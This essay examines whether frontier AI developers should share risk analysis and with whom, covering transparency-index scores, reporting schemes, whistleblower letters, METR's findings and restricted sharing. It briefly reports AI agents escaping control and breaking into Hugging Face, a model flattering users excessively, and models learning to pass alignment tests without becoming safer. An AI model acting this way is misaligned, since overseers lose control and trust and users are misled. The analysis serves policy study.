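# Whether AI developers should share their risk analysis, and who should take part in the discussion

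## What AI developers know that outsiders do not

Companies that train advanced AI models also test whether they are dangerous, record what goes wrong, and forecast what the next models will be able to do. People outside the companies see some of this material and cannot obtain the rest. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about how much of it developers should share, with whom, and who should take part in the discussion that follows.

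A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The companies in this group change over time. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, while OpenAI limited its most capable security model to approved customers. The argument mostly concerns Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Risk analysis* means a developer's tests, records, forecasts and judgements about the harm its systems could do. Harm includes economic harm such as lost jobs, so risk analysis covers figures on who uses a model for what work as well as tests of whether the model can help somebody make a pathogen.

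### What a developer holds

Developers gather evidence at each stage of a model's life. During training, they save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that staff can load and test, and they record the data, computing power, faults and cost of the run. Staff may then use the new model in-house before anyone else does. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a lengthy process for many models, with internal deployment, trusted outside testers and limited trials coming before general availability. After release, developers also have logs of how customers use the model and of incidents, including misuse, break-ins and cases where the model does something it should not.

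The developer can also measure how much of its own research AI now does. That figure particularly matters to outsiders because a company whose models do much of its research may reach the next level of capability sooner than its past pace suggests.

The table gives the usual position for each kind of evidence. Individual companies have at times gone further.

| What the developer holds | Who outside can see it |
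|---|---|
| Tests of unreleased models and checkpoints | Government bodies and contracted evaluators, for the models the developer offers them. Everyone, for the results it later publishes. Early checkpoints mostly stay inside. |
| Records of training runs | Mostly nobody. Wan and colleagues found two companies of 13 that published the computing power used in the final run. |
| Records of the company's internal use of its models | Mostly nobody, apart from an evaluator whom the company lets in. |
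| Incident logs | Everyone, for the cases the company writes up. Governments, for what the company reports in confidence or the law requires. |
| Data on how customers use the models | Everyone, for summaries, where the company issues them. Nobody, for the full records. |
| Measures and forecasts of AI's part in the company's research | Everyone, for the figures the company announces. The records behind them mostly stay inside. |

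AI developers publish results more often than the records behind them. Anthropic's threat reports are a good example. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes the September 2026 edition, which covers a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali and an attempt to develop weapons guidance software in Yemen. These cases are far more specific than most public discussion of AI risk, but outsiders cannot work out the rate of misuse from them unless the company also publishes how much traffic it searched and what it left out.

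Records of how a company uses its own computers are harder to get, and published figures can be hard to interpret. In December 2026, *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, put Anthropic's spending on computing at $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, with 27% going on paid use of its models and 73% on training, research and free users, among other things. The article gives no source for this split, which bears directly on how hard a company is pushing towards its next model. Világgazdaság also reports that Anthropic has put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Outsiders can't judge from the date alone whether six weeks is long enough to accomplish anything; they would want to see the forecasts and test results that the company had.

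### What sharing can mean

Sharing a risk analysis can mean three different things. A developer can publish a conclusion, such as that a model stays below the company's threshold for biological risk. It can publish the evidence behind the conclusion, including the test questions, the scores, how hard the testers tried and what counted as success. Or it can let outsiders run the model, read the logs and redo the analysis.

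PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI restricted, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. That number is a conclusion. The evidence for it would include the flaws themselves, the amount of help people gave the model, and the false alarms it raised. Raw access would let outsiders run the model on code they choose. Publishing a list of unrepaired browser flaws would be irresponsible, so moving from conclusions to evidence to raw access is not always an improvement.

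Even when a company publishes a fair amount, its evidence may fall well short of supporting its conclusion. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analysis of the biological-risk tests that OpenAI ran on an earlier model, o1-preview. The analyst praised OpenAI for sharing the tests but concluded that such multiple-choice questions could not settle whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Outsiders could not have reached that view if OpenAI had published only its conclusion.

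Developers write up risk analysis in three main kinds of document. A *system card* comes out with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. It usually gives conclusions with some evidence, but companies vary a good deal in how much they include and when they publish. Transformer notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety test results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Cards can also get shorter and less detailed from one model to the next. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's card for o3 was much sparser on how the company enforces its usage policies than its earlier card for GPT-4, which described reviewers, automated detection, warnings, suspensions and bans.

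A system card accompanies a release, so a model that a company uses only in-house may never get one. In a *risk report*, a developer or an evaluator periodically assesses the overall risk from the developer's systems, including unreleased ones. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model will not help a novice build a weapon, both because it lacks certain knowledge and because filters catch the requests that matter, and attach test results for each reason. A reader can then challenge a specific reason, which is hard to do with a loose collection of scores.

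A developer can share any of these documents in several ways. Publication reaches everybody, including rivals and criminals. A developer can instead report to a government in confidence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leans towards this approach, since signatories must document their models but the code only encourages them to consider making the documentation public. A developer can also give access to evaluators, outside organisations that test models or review safety claims, usually under a contract that also governs what they may say afterwards. In *embedded evaluation*, the evaluators' staff work inside the company with some of the access that employees have. Finally, a developer's staff can present findings and forecasts to outsiders in an open discussion. Unlike readers of a document, the outsiders can ask follow-up questions, though the developer still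 chooses what to present.

### How much developers disclose now

The most systematic measure of developers' transparency, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, covers only what they publish. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile it. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which many products are built. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they also aimed to get developers to share more. The third edition, from December 2025, still seems to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results as news in October 2026.

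The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and cost. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and the remaining 36 concern what happens after release. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on themselves against the indicators, and seven did. The team wrote reports for six more, including Anthropic and xAI, using public documents that an AI agent helped find. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could respond, and final scores were 9.71 points higher on average. The rise came partly from companies clarifying and correcting their disclosures, which suggests that a conversation can bring out information that a request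 for documents does not.

The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for lowest, at 14. The three leading frontier companies scored in the middle, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35. (The paper also gives Anthropic's score as 43 in one place, but only 46 fits the average.) Companies were most secretive about inputs, averaging 9.2 points out of 34.

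For risk analysis the individual indicators are more telling than the totals. Sorted by what each company shared, they look like this:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The list of risks it considered | 9 |
| Thresholds at which it treats a risk as unacceptable | 7 |
| Which outside parties it contracted to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
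| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts with which others could repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlapped with its test questions | 0 |

The numbers fall as the rows move from conclusions towards evidence. The bottom row concerns overlap between the training data and the test questions. If a model has already met the questions in training, a high score may reflect memory, so a reader who doesn't know the overlap cannot tell how far to trust a capability score. Wan and colleagues offer a commercial explanation for the difference between capabilities and risks. Good capability results help to sell a model, while published risks may help somebody to sue.

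Anthropic answered 27 of the indicators with a standard statement that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its 30 refusals. It said that details of training data could help an attacker poison the data, and that figures on computing power could help rivals or "bad actors" reverse-engineer its methods. Some of these concerns are surely right. Yet both companies were among the eight that described how they protect their models from theft, where one might expect the security argument to be strongest. It seems that general descriptions often do no harm, and that the hard cases involve specific details.

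The average disclosure score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. I would be cautious about reading that fall as a collapse in disclosure, because the scores are less comparable than they look.

Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The lower participation matters because the reports that the team had to write itself scored about half as much as those written by companies.

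Comparing only the companies scored in both years is a little more informative. Seven of those nine scored lower the second time, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Part of Mistral's fall may come from the method, because it had stopped writing its own report. The clearest evidence comes from small, specific omissions. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped giving the size of its training data. Some companies did disclose less, but the 17-point drop is a poor estimate of how much less.

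The Index has other limits for this purpose. A point for disclosing water use counts as much as a point for disclosing risk tests. A company can earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. The scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them. No indicator covers AI's role in a developer's own research. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the spread of scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and IBM's score of 95 does show that near-complete disclosure is possible. But IBM put the cost of one of its models at about $10 million and sells to businesses that want such assurances, so its example doesn't show how much a company at the frontier would lose by being as open.

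Legal duties to disclose have so far had less effect than one might expect. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so as of March 2026. Of the five summaries they could find and review, mostly from small open-source teams, four met the standard. Penalties began only in August, so the leading developers may have published summaries since.

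Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both have professional ties to Partnership on AI, a body that issues disclosure recommendations, suggest that companies decide what to publish by asking who it is for and which decisions it should inform. The same questions apply to information shared privately. A biosecurity official needs to know immediately if a model can explain a new way to make a weapon, and may want that kept from everyone else. An economist studying jobs needs usage records that cover many months. A government considering whether to slow a training run needs the developer's forecasts. For now, the developer mostly decides what each of them gets. Some people want developers to publish the evidence widely, while others want them to share it only with a small, vetted group. Still others distrust any discussion that the companies lead, or want the law to require disclosure.

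## The case for sharing the evidence widely

The case for wide sharing starts from *information asymmetry*, in which one party to a decision knows things that the others need to know but cannot find out. Much of the case comes from people who work or have worked at frontier developers and have seen some of the evidence themselves.

1. Developers hold decisive evidence about the risk. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter by current and former employees, wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are.
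2. Decisions about the risk belong to more people than the developers. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he gave as a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the rest of the world will surely want a vote on AI, and deserves one.
3. Those people cannot decide well without the evidence. Transformer quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy researcher who went on to advise the White House. They hold that deliberative regulation is "simply impossible" if the public and many experts have no idea what companies are building.
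4. So developers should share the evidence with them.

Taken literally, this argument supports sharing the analysis with whoever takes part in the decision. It supports publication only if the public takes part, as Clark thinks it should, or if publishing is the only practical way to reach the people who do. Much of the disagreement is about the difference between sharing with participants and publishing.

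Hardly anyone disputes that developers know more than outsiders. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, comes closest to disputing that outsiders should share in decisions about slowing down. He argues that a company worried about its unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. In NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), Clark replies that one company's restraint does not relieve the pressure on all of them to compete. If Clark is right, no developer can make the most important decision alone, and the others who must help make it need to know what each developer knows.

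Other critics doubt that decisions should wait for evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants transparency laws first and binding rules later, once disclosures have shown what the rules should require. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei himself expects extremely powerful AI within a year or two, while nearly three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT and California's adoption of SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) complains that people who want compelling evidence before any far-reaching policy do not always offer substantive recommendations of their own. These good objections to waiting are much weaker as objections to sharing evidence, because a government can require disclosure and other safeguards at the same time, and it would probably write better safeguards if it had the evidence.

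Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, accepts most of the argument but rejects the conclusion. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic cut a great deal of evidence from the report before publication. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them partly on commercial grounds and partly on the grounds that explaining what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR. People who think the danger is grave will give little weight to the commercial reason, but they have to take the second one seriously, and supporters of publication need an answer to it.

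### What to report, and to whom

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes how sharing might work in practice. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer. The paper proposes reporting intended to alert governments and others to new risks, let developers learn from each other's safety work, and show policymakers enough of the technology to regulate it sensibly. It sorts the information into three categories, each with its own recipients. The examples in the table come from the paper's appendix on biosecurity.

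| Category | Example | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | A list of the biology-related data that the developer used in training | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Results of tests of whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen | Governments, participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | How the developer checks the identity of users who want access to sensitive capabilities | Governments, participating developers and independent experts |

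"Harms" here includes near misses, where a system could have caused damage but did not. The public database of AI incidents that Kolt and colleagues examined recorded only tangible harms from systems already in use, so a danger that a developer noticed and contained would not have appeared in it.

A developer would receive other developers' safety information only if it contributed its own. This rule gives companies a reason to join and stops them from free-riding on their rivals. To qualify as recipients, governments would need to keep secrets, understand what they receive, have the authority and resources to act on it, and act impartially. Kolt and colleagues describe this combination as a new capability that governments will have to develop.

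The scheme's proponents also anticipate reasons why a company might stay out. If a company fears for its reputation, the scheme can remove its name from reports that go to other developers and experts, while governments still see who sent them. If it fears that rivals will hold back, all of them can put down a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. A law could protect companies from liability that arises from reporting and punish those that report falsely. However, a duty to share safety test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously, and a penalty for false reports would not stop a company from skipping tests.

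Kolt and colleagues would have developers share with governments, competitors and experts, under security strict enough to keep the material from everyone else, including the public. They admit that their categories overlap. An alignment technique, meaning a method for making a model behave as its developer intends, can be both a safeguard and an improvement in capability, and they do not settle who should see it. The evidence that Anthropic withheld in November 2026 also fits two categories. An explanation of why research is going faster helps outsiders judge the danger, which is a reason to show it to independent experts. But it also describes how to build better models, and the scheme would share that information only with governments.

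### From goodwill to "force us"

Kolt and colleagues thought that developers could begin by reporting voluntarily, but Hilton and colleagues were less hopeful. Of the 13 signatories of their June 2024 letter, 11 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six withheld their names. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, that they had only weak obligations to share information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and that they could not all "be relied upon to share it voluntarily". The European Union and California have since added some obligations, but the financial incentives are surely no weaker.

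The letter's signatories asked companies to let employees speak about risk, but did not ask them to publish their evidence. Companies would give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk, set up an anonymous route for concerns to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and allow open criticism so long as it protects trade secrets. They would also not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed. The signatories reasoned that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. Quartz reported that OpenAI employees who refused to sign its confidentiality agreement lost their equity, and that Kokotajlo had given up his so that he could criticise the company openly.

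Whistleblowers are a poor substitute for disclosure, because an employee can usually say that something is wrong but cannot hand over the logs and test results that would let others judge how serious it is. The letter is more persuasive as a prediction that companies would keep quiet about problems. In September 2026, NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reported that independent researchers had found further incidents in which OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, had escaped its control. The researchers say that the company knew about these incidents and kept quiet. OpenAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment. If the researchers are right, OpenAI did what the letter warned about.

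At a conference in Berkeley in October 2025, Clark went further than the letter, telling listeners who worry about jobs to "force us to share economic data". He said much the same about mental health, child safety and misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend). He thinks people in the field spend too much time trying to convince others of their own fears, and should listen more to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He makes both requests because he wants people's anxieties to determine what companies have to disclose. He also expected some sort of crisis, and wanted the disclosure rules in place before it came.

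It is unusual for a company's co-founder to ask for this, but Clark doesn't say who would do the forcing. Letting public worries set the list is also a problem, because people can only ask for what they suspect exists. A teachers' union can ask how pupils use chatbots, but before the summer of 2026 it would probably not have thought to ask how many agents had escaped a test environment. Listening to the public can show which facts people care about, but someone who knows the technology also has to look for facts that nobody has thought to request.

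In March 2026 Anthropic put Clark in charge of a new in-house group, the Anthropic Institute, with a mission close to the one he had described. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that it had about 30 staff, drawn from three existing teams that test models for dangerous capabilities, study how people use them and measure their economic effects. In announcing the Institute, Anthropic claimed that it has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". The company promised candid reports and "a two-way street", in which the Institute would engage with workers and industries facing displacement and what it learned would influence its research and the company's conduct.

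Anthropic's *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (2026) followed in May and set out a research agenda covering the economy, threats and society's resilience to them, AI in everyday use, and AI's part in AI research. Anthropic promised more frequent and more detailed data on how people use its models at work, research on where society most needs better defences, and more information on how AI tools had sped up its own work. The Institute would also share its findings with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose job is to keep Anthropic working for humanity's long-term benefit.

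Anthropic has kept some of these promises. *Societal Impacts*, the page of one of the three teams, presents interviews with nearly 81,000 people about what they want and fear from AI, and a dataset for independent researchers. However, the interviewees were all users of Claude, the company's chatbot, so the study cannot replace talking to workers who have never used AI but may lose their jobs to it. The agenda also promised more detail on the speed of Anthropic's own research, but the company redacted the central evidence on this from METR's report. McCandlish said that a report with the company's own analysis would follow within weeks. The Institute's vantage point makes it a valuable source, but also means that outsiders must take its account largely on trust, which is the problem that sharing was supposed to solve.

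### Why producing evidence comes before verifying claims

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, thinks that much of the decisive evidence does not exist yet, whereas the arguments so far mostly assume that it is already in a developer's files. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) responded to a debate about what outside evaluators should do. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their training after a series of incidents with misbehaving agents. Many people wanted evaluators to verify promises to slow down, assess safety cases and audit whether companies follow their own safety policies.

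Cotra considers these valuable roles but thinks the debate has "the cart before the horse", because an auditor needs a claim precise enough to be true or false and an accepted way of checking it. Neither is available for loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them. Companies' claims about this risk are too general, and no company has made public claims that cover all the important questions. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a capable system would try to undermine its overseers. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, but a model may have learned during training to do well on such tests without becoming any safer. Even a forecast for the next few months is uncertain, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI will suddenly produce far more powerful ones.

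Developers' public statements can be too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Clark told NPR that Anthropic had slowed down several times in its history, but he did not say what it had slowed, when, or for how long. Their longer documents can have a similar weakness. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited was weak evidence.

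Cotra wants shared technical standards for managing loss of control, enforced across the industry and eventually across borders. To agree on standards, people first need to agree on how large the risk is now, what each company does about it, and how well that works. They cannot do this without far more and far better evidence, so producing that evidence comes first. Companies should do much of this themselves. Outside investigators can help by working as scientists do, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding inventive ways to test them, instead of checking a list of the company's assertions.

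If she is right, a rule that makes companies publish what they have would yield less than its supporters hope. The developers' main advantage would be having models, logs and staff that could be used to produce the evidence, so outsiders would need access to those as well as to documents. It also matters which documents a rule requires. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Ball and Kokotajlo propose that developers disclose important new capabilities observed during training, the document that defines how a model should behave, and their safety cases. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* prefers risk reports. As long as nobody knows how to demonstrate safety, risk reports seem the better choice. A company that has to argue that its system is safe will produce the best argument it can find, whereas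 one that has to estimate the risk can admit that the risk is high or that it doesn't know.

### Which benefits depend on publication

Cotra wants investigators to practise *evidence transparency*, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers could then form their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the investigators' judgement, though they would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying. She expects three benefits, which depend on publication to different degrees.

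One reason to share the evidence widely is to build common knowledge between companies, which need to know what their rivals do about safety in enough detail to try it on their own systems. Competitors find it hard, both socially and legally, to exchange such details in private, so they mostly learn from each other's publications. Cotra often talks to company researchers who read rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas about training and monitoring but find too little detail there. A private exchange, such as the reciprocal scheme of Kolt and colleagues, could in principle provide this detail instead. Cotra agrees, but says people have tried private sharing and found it very difficult. Publication is therefore easier for now, but if a government ran the exchange and gave companies legal protection, they could learn from each other without the public seeing anything.

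Publication would also bring in scientists from outside the companies. They come from a different community and have different incentives. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they would gain much less from faster progress than the companies' employees would. Cotra expects that standards written with their help would strike a very different balance between safety and speed. Sharing the analysis only with a vetted group would keep part of this benefit, because a biologist with a security clearance would still have no financial stake in an AI company. How much would depend on who chose the members, what they could ask and whom they could talk to.

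Cotra's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes how METR prepared an earlier report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The investigators had to show in advance how each question bore on misalignment, so they could not simply ask a company to describe its training process. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, while the companies could still demand redactions, only a very small group inside METR could discuss the material. When a wider range of peers saw it, they raised many new considerations.

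This is one participant's account, and she would like more access. It also supports a larger group with fewer restrictions more clearly than it supports publication. A hundred vetted scientists who could ask what they liked and talk among themselves would avoid most of these difficulties, but the group would still lack anyone whom nobody had thought to vet. OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users excessively. Transformer suggests that outside experts might have spotted the mistake, but it is hard to know beforehand which experts those would have been.

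The last benefit, a check on the evaluators, depends most on publication. If evaluators announce only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell a lenient evaluator from a rigorous one, and a company can choose the lenient one. A second vetted group could review the first group's work, but everyone else would then have to trust the second group instead.

The dispute over METR's report on Anthropic shows what happens when outsiders cannot make this check. METR concluded that progress at the company was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that, for the most part, no one knows how convincing the data are. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Critics had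 already questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Those ties would matter less if readers could inspect the data, but for now they have to judge the figure largely by METR's reputation. Soon afterwards OpenAI released richer data about itself and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. The difference may lie in the companies or in the methods, and outsiders would need comparable evidence from both companies to find out.

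Cotra does not think complete evidence transparency is achievable, because investigators have limited time and companies will insist on protecting intellectual property. When METR investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can. The shortage of investigators may be harder to fix than the redactions. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has warned that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Publication helps a little, because outside readers can do some of the analysis that a small staff has no time for.

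Redwood Research proposes a way to make redaction less damaging. A company would publish its redaction policy and cut only key intellectual property that has little bearing on risk, and perhaps very dangerous information. It would also flag every cut that hides something readers need to judge the risk. This would work well for most trade secrets, but it would not settle the argument over Anthropic's redactions, where the valuable secret was apparently also the evidence of risk.

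The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has proposed going much further. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, and almost anything an AI researcher could see or do, including training code and experiments, would be open to everyone. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customers' data would stay secret. *ai 2040 transparency plan* argues for this "total research transparency" mainly because it would help governments and companies make better decisions, and next because it would protect against abuses of power. In her essay on the plan, Cotra likes the idea, mainly because outsiders would no longer have to guess in advance which facts mattered, and could see for themselves whether a company was breaking a rule. But she points out that the companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property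 and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects people will have to settle for something more limited.

Plan A addresses McCandlish's worry about a roadmap because, although everyone would learn how to go faster, the agreement would restrain them from doing so. Without such an agreement, the same openness could well have the effect he fears. For now, the safest things to publish are measurements that show how fast a company is moving without revealing its methods. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published one in November 2026, showing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved over time. He says the company also called on other developers to do the same and suggested using the figure to help pace development. Outsiders could use such curves to compare companies and notice a sudden acceleration. But to work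 out how much of the acceleration came from AI doing the research and how much from bigger computers, they would need the records that companies are least willing to publish.

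## The case for sharing only with a small, vetted group

A developer can show a few trusted people material that it could never publish. US government testers, for example, often receive unreleased models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Those versions best reveal what a model can do, but they would also be useful to criminals. People who favour restricted sharing mostly agree that outsiders need the evidence, but argue that a small audience can see more of it, and sooner, because the developer doesn't first have to remove everything that someone could use to cause harm.

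Supporters of restricted sharing give four reasons for keeping the audience small. Some details would help an attacker, rival states might steal the models, competitors would profit from trade secrets, and people report problems more freely when the reports stay private. These reasons apply to different material and justify excluding different people, so a good reason to hide one page of a report may not apply to the next.

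### Details that would help an attacker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *information hazard* for the harm that true information can cause when it becomes known. Biologists have long argued about such hazards. By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and the mutations. Scientists and health officials who needed those details would get them privately.

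The private channel was never set up. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, experts could not settle who would hold the missing details or who would decide which laboratories could have them, and they preferred full publication. Laboratories that monitor wild viruses for dangerous changes also had a use for the list of mutations. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the papers and backed publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. One practical lesson for AI is that unless a vetted group already has members, rules and a secure way to share information, the only choices in an emergency are to publish the details or withhold them from everyone.

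Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), ask when publication helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends largely on whether attackers would have found the information anyway and whether defenders have a fix they can spread quickly. A software company can repair a flaw and update millions of computers within days, but nobody can protect people against a new virus that fast. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn against simply copying computer security's disclosure practices into AI. On their reasoning, a developer could publish the browser flaws its model found once the browser's maker has repaired them, but it might never be able to publish a model's working instructions for a pathogen.

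The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding the prompts that get past a model's safeguards, the dangerous answers and any unrepaired flaw, but not the fact that a model crossed a danger threshold, how hard the testers tried or how often they succeeded. Forecasts and figures on jobs are of little use to an attacker. Governments have sometimes made roughly this distinction. Khanna (2026), a letter from a Democratic congressman to the commerce secretary, quotes an assessment that American and British testers published in July 2026. They found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A would-be attacker learned a little from that, but anyone could download K3 and find out by trying it.

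### Theft by rival states

A spy would much rather steal a model before its release than after, because waiting leaves the thief months behind. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, points out that theft also looks cheap compared with a training run that costs close to $1 billion and needs chips that export controls are meant to keep from America's rivals. The think tank RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, from one that deters hobbyists to one that withstands the world's best attackers. In 2025 Google described Gemini 2.5 as in line with level two. The same year, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

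The danger of theft is a strong reason to guard a model's weights, its training code and the details of the company's own security. It is also a reason to have outsiders test the model on the developer's computers and to limit how many organisations hold a copy, since thieves could break into any of them. But publishing a model's test scores doesn't let anyone steal it. The commentary treats the danger of theft as a reason for more disclosure to the government, which can't tell whether a company's defences are adequate without knowing both what the company has built and how the company protects it.

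### Trade secrets

A company has less reason to pay for research, including safety research, if rivals can copy a method as soon as the company discovers it. That is a reason to keep the method from competitors, but not from government testers or academic economists, who don't sell AI models. A contract that forbids them to pass the information on is usually enough protection. Trade secrets also lose value over time, and in a field that moves this fast, many probably lose it within a year or two.

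Restricted sharing works best in the case that supporters of publication found hardest, Anthropic's cuts to METR's report. A vetted group could read the missing explanation of the speed-up, check whether it supports METR's figure, and announce its conclusion without publishing the explanation. Everyone else would still have to trust the figure, but they would be relying on more than one organisation.

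### Candour

The remaining argument concerns what people are willing to say. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, holds that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. It names aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have dealt with similar problems, but describes no scheme from either. In the United States, the two industries protect candour in very different ways.

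NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The aviation regulator had first tried to collect reports itself, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics now send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and puts the reports in a database that anyone can search. The regulator waives the penalty for most accidental violations if the person reports within ten days, though accidents and crimes get no protection. Candour in aviation therefore requires anonymity, but the reports can still be public.

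After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect and rate each plant. The companies' chief executives learn each other's ratings, but the public doesn't. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives the institute a good deal of credit for safer plants. But he also describes how it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the government regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Private criticism seems to work better when it is backed by a regulator that has its own inspectors and publishes its reports.

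The aviation model is the more attractive of the two, but it would be hard to copy. An anonymous report in aviation could come from any of many pilots, whereas there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company had lost control of its agents. Removing names would therefore protect individual employees better than it would protect their employers. A promise not to punish honest reports might encourage candour more than anonymity would.

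### Governments that test unreleased models

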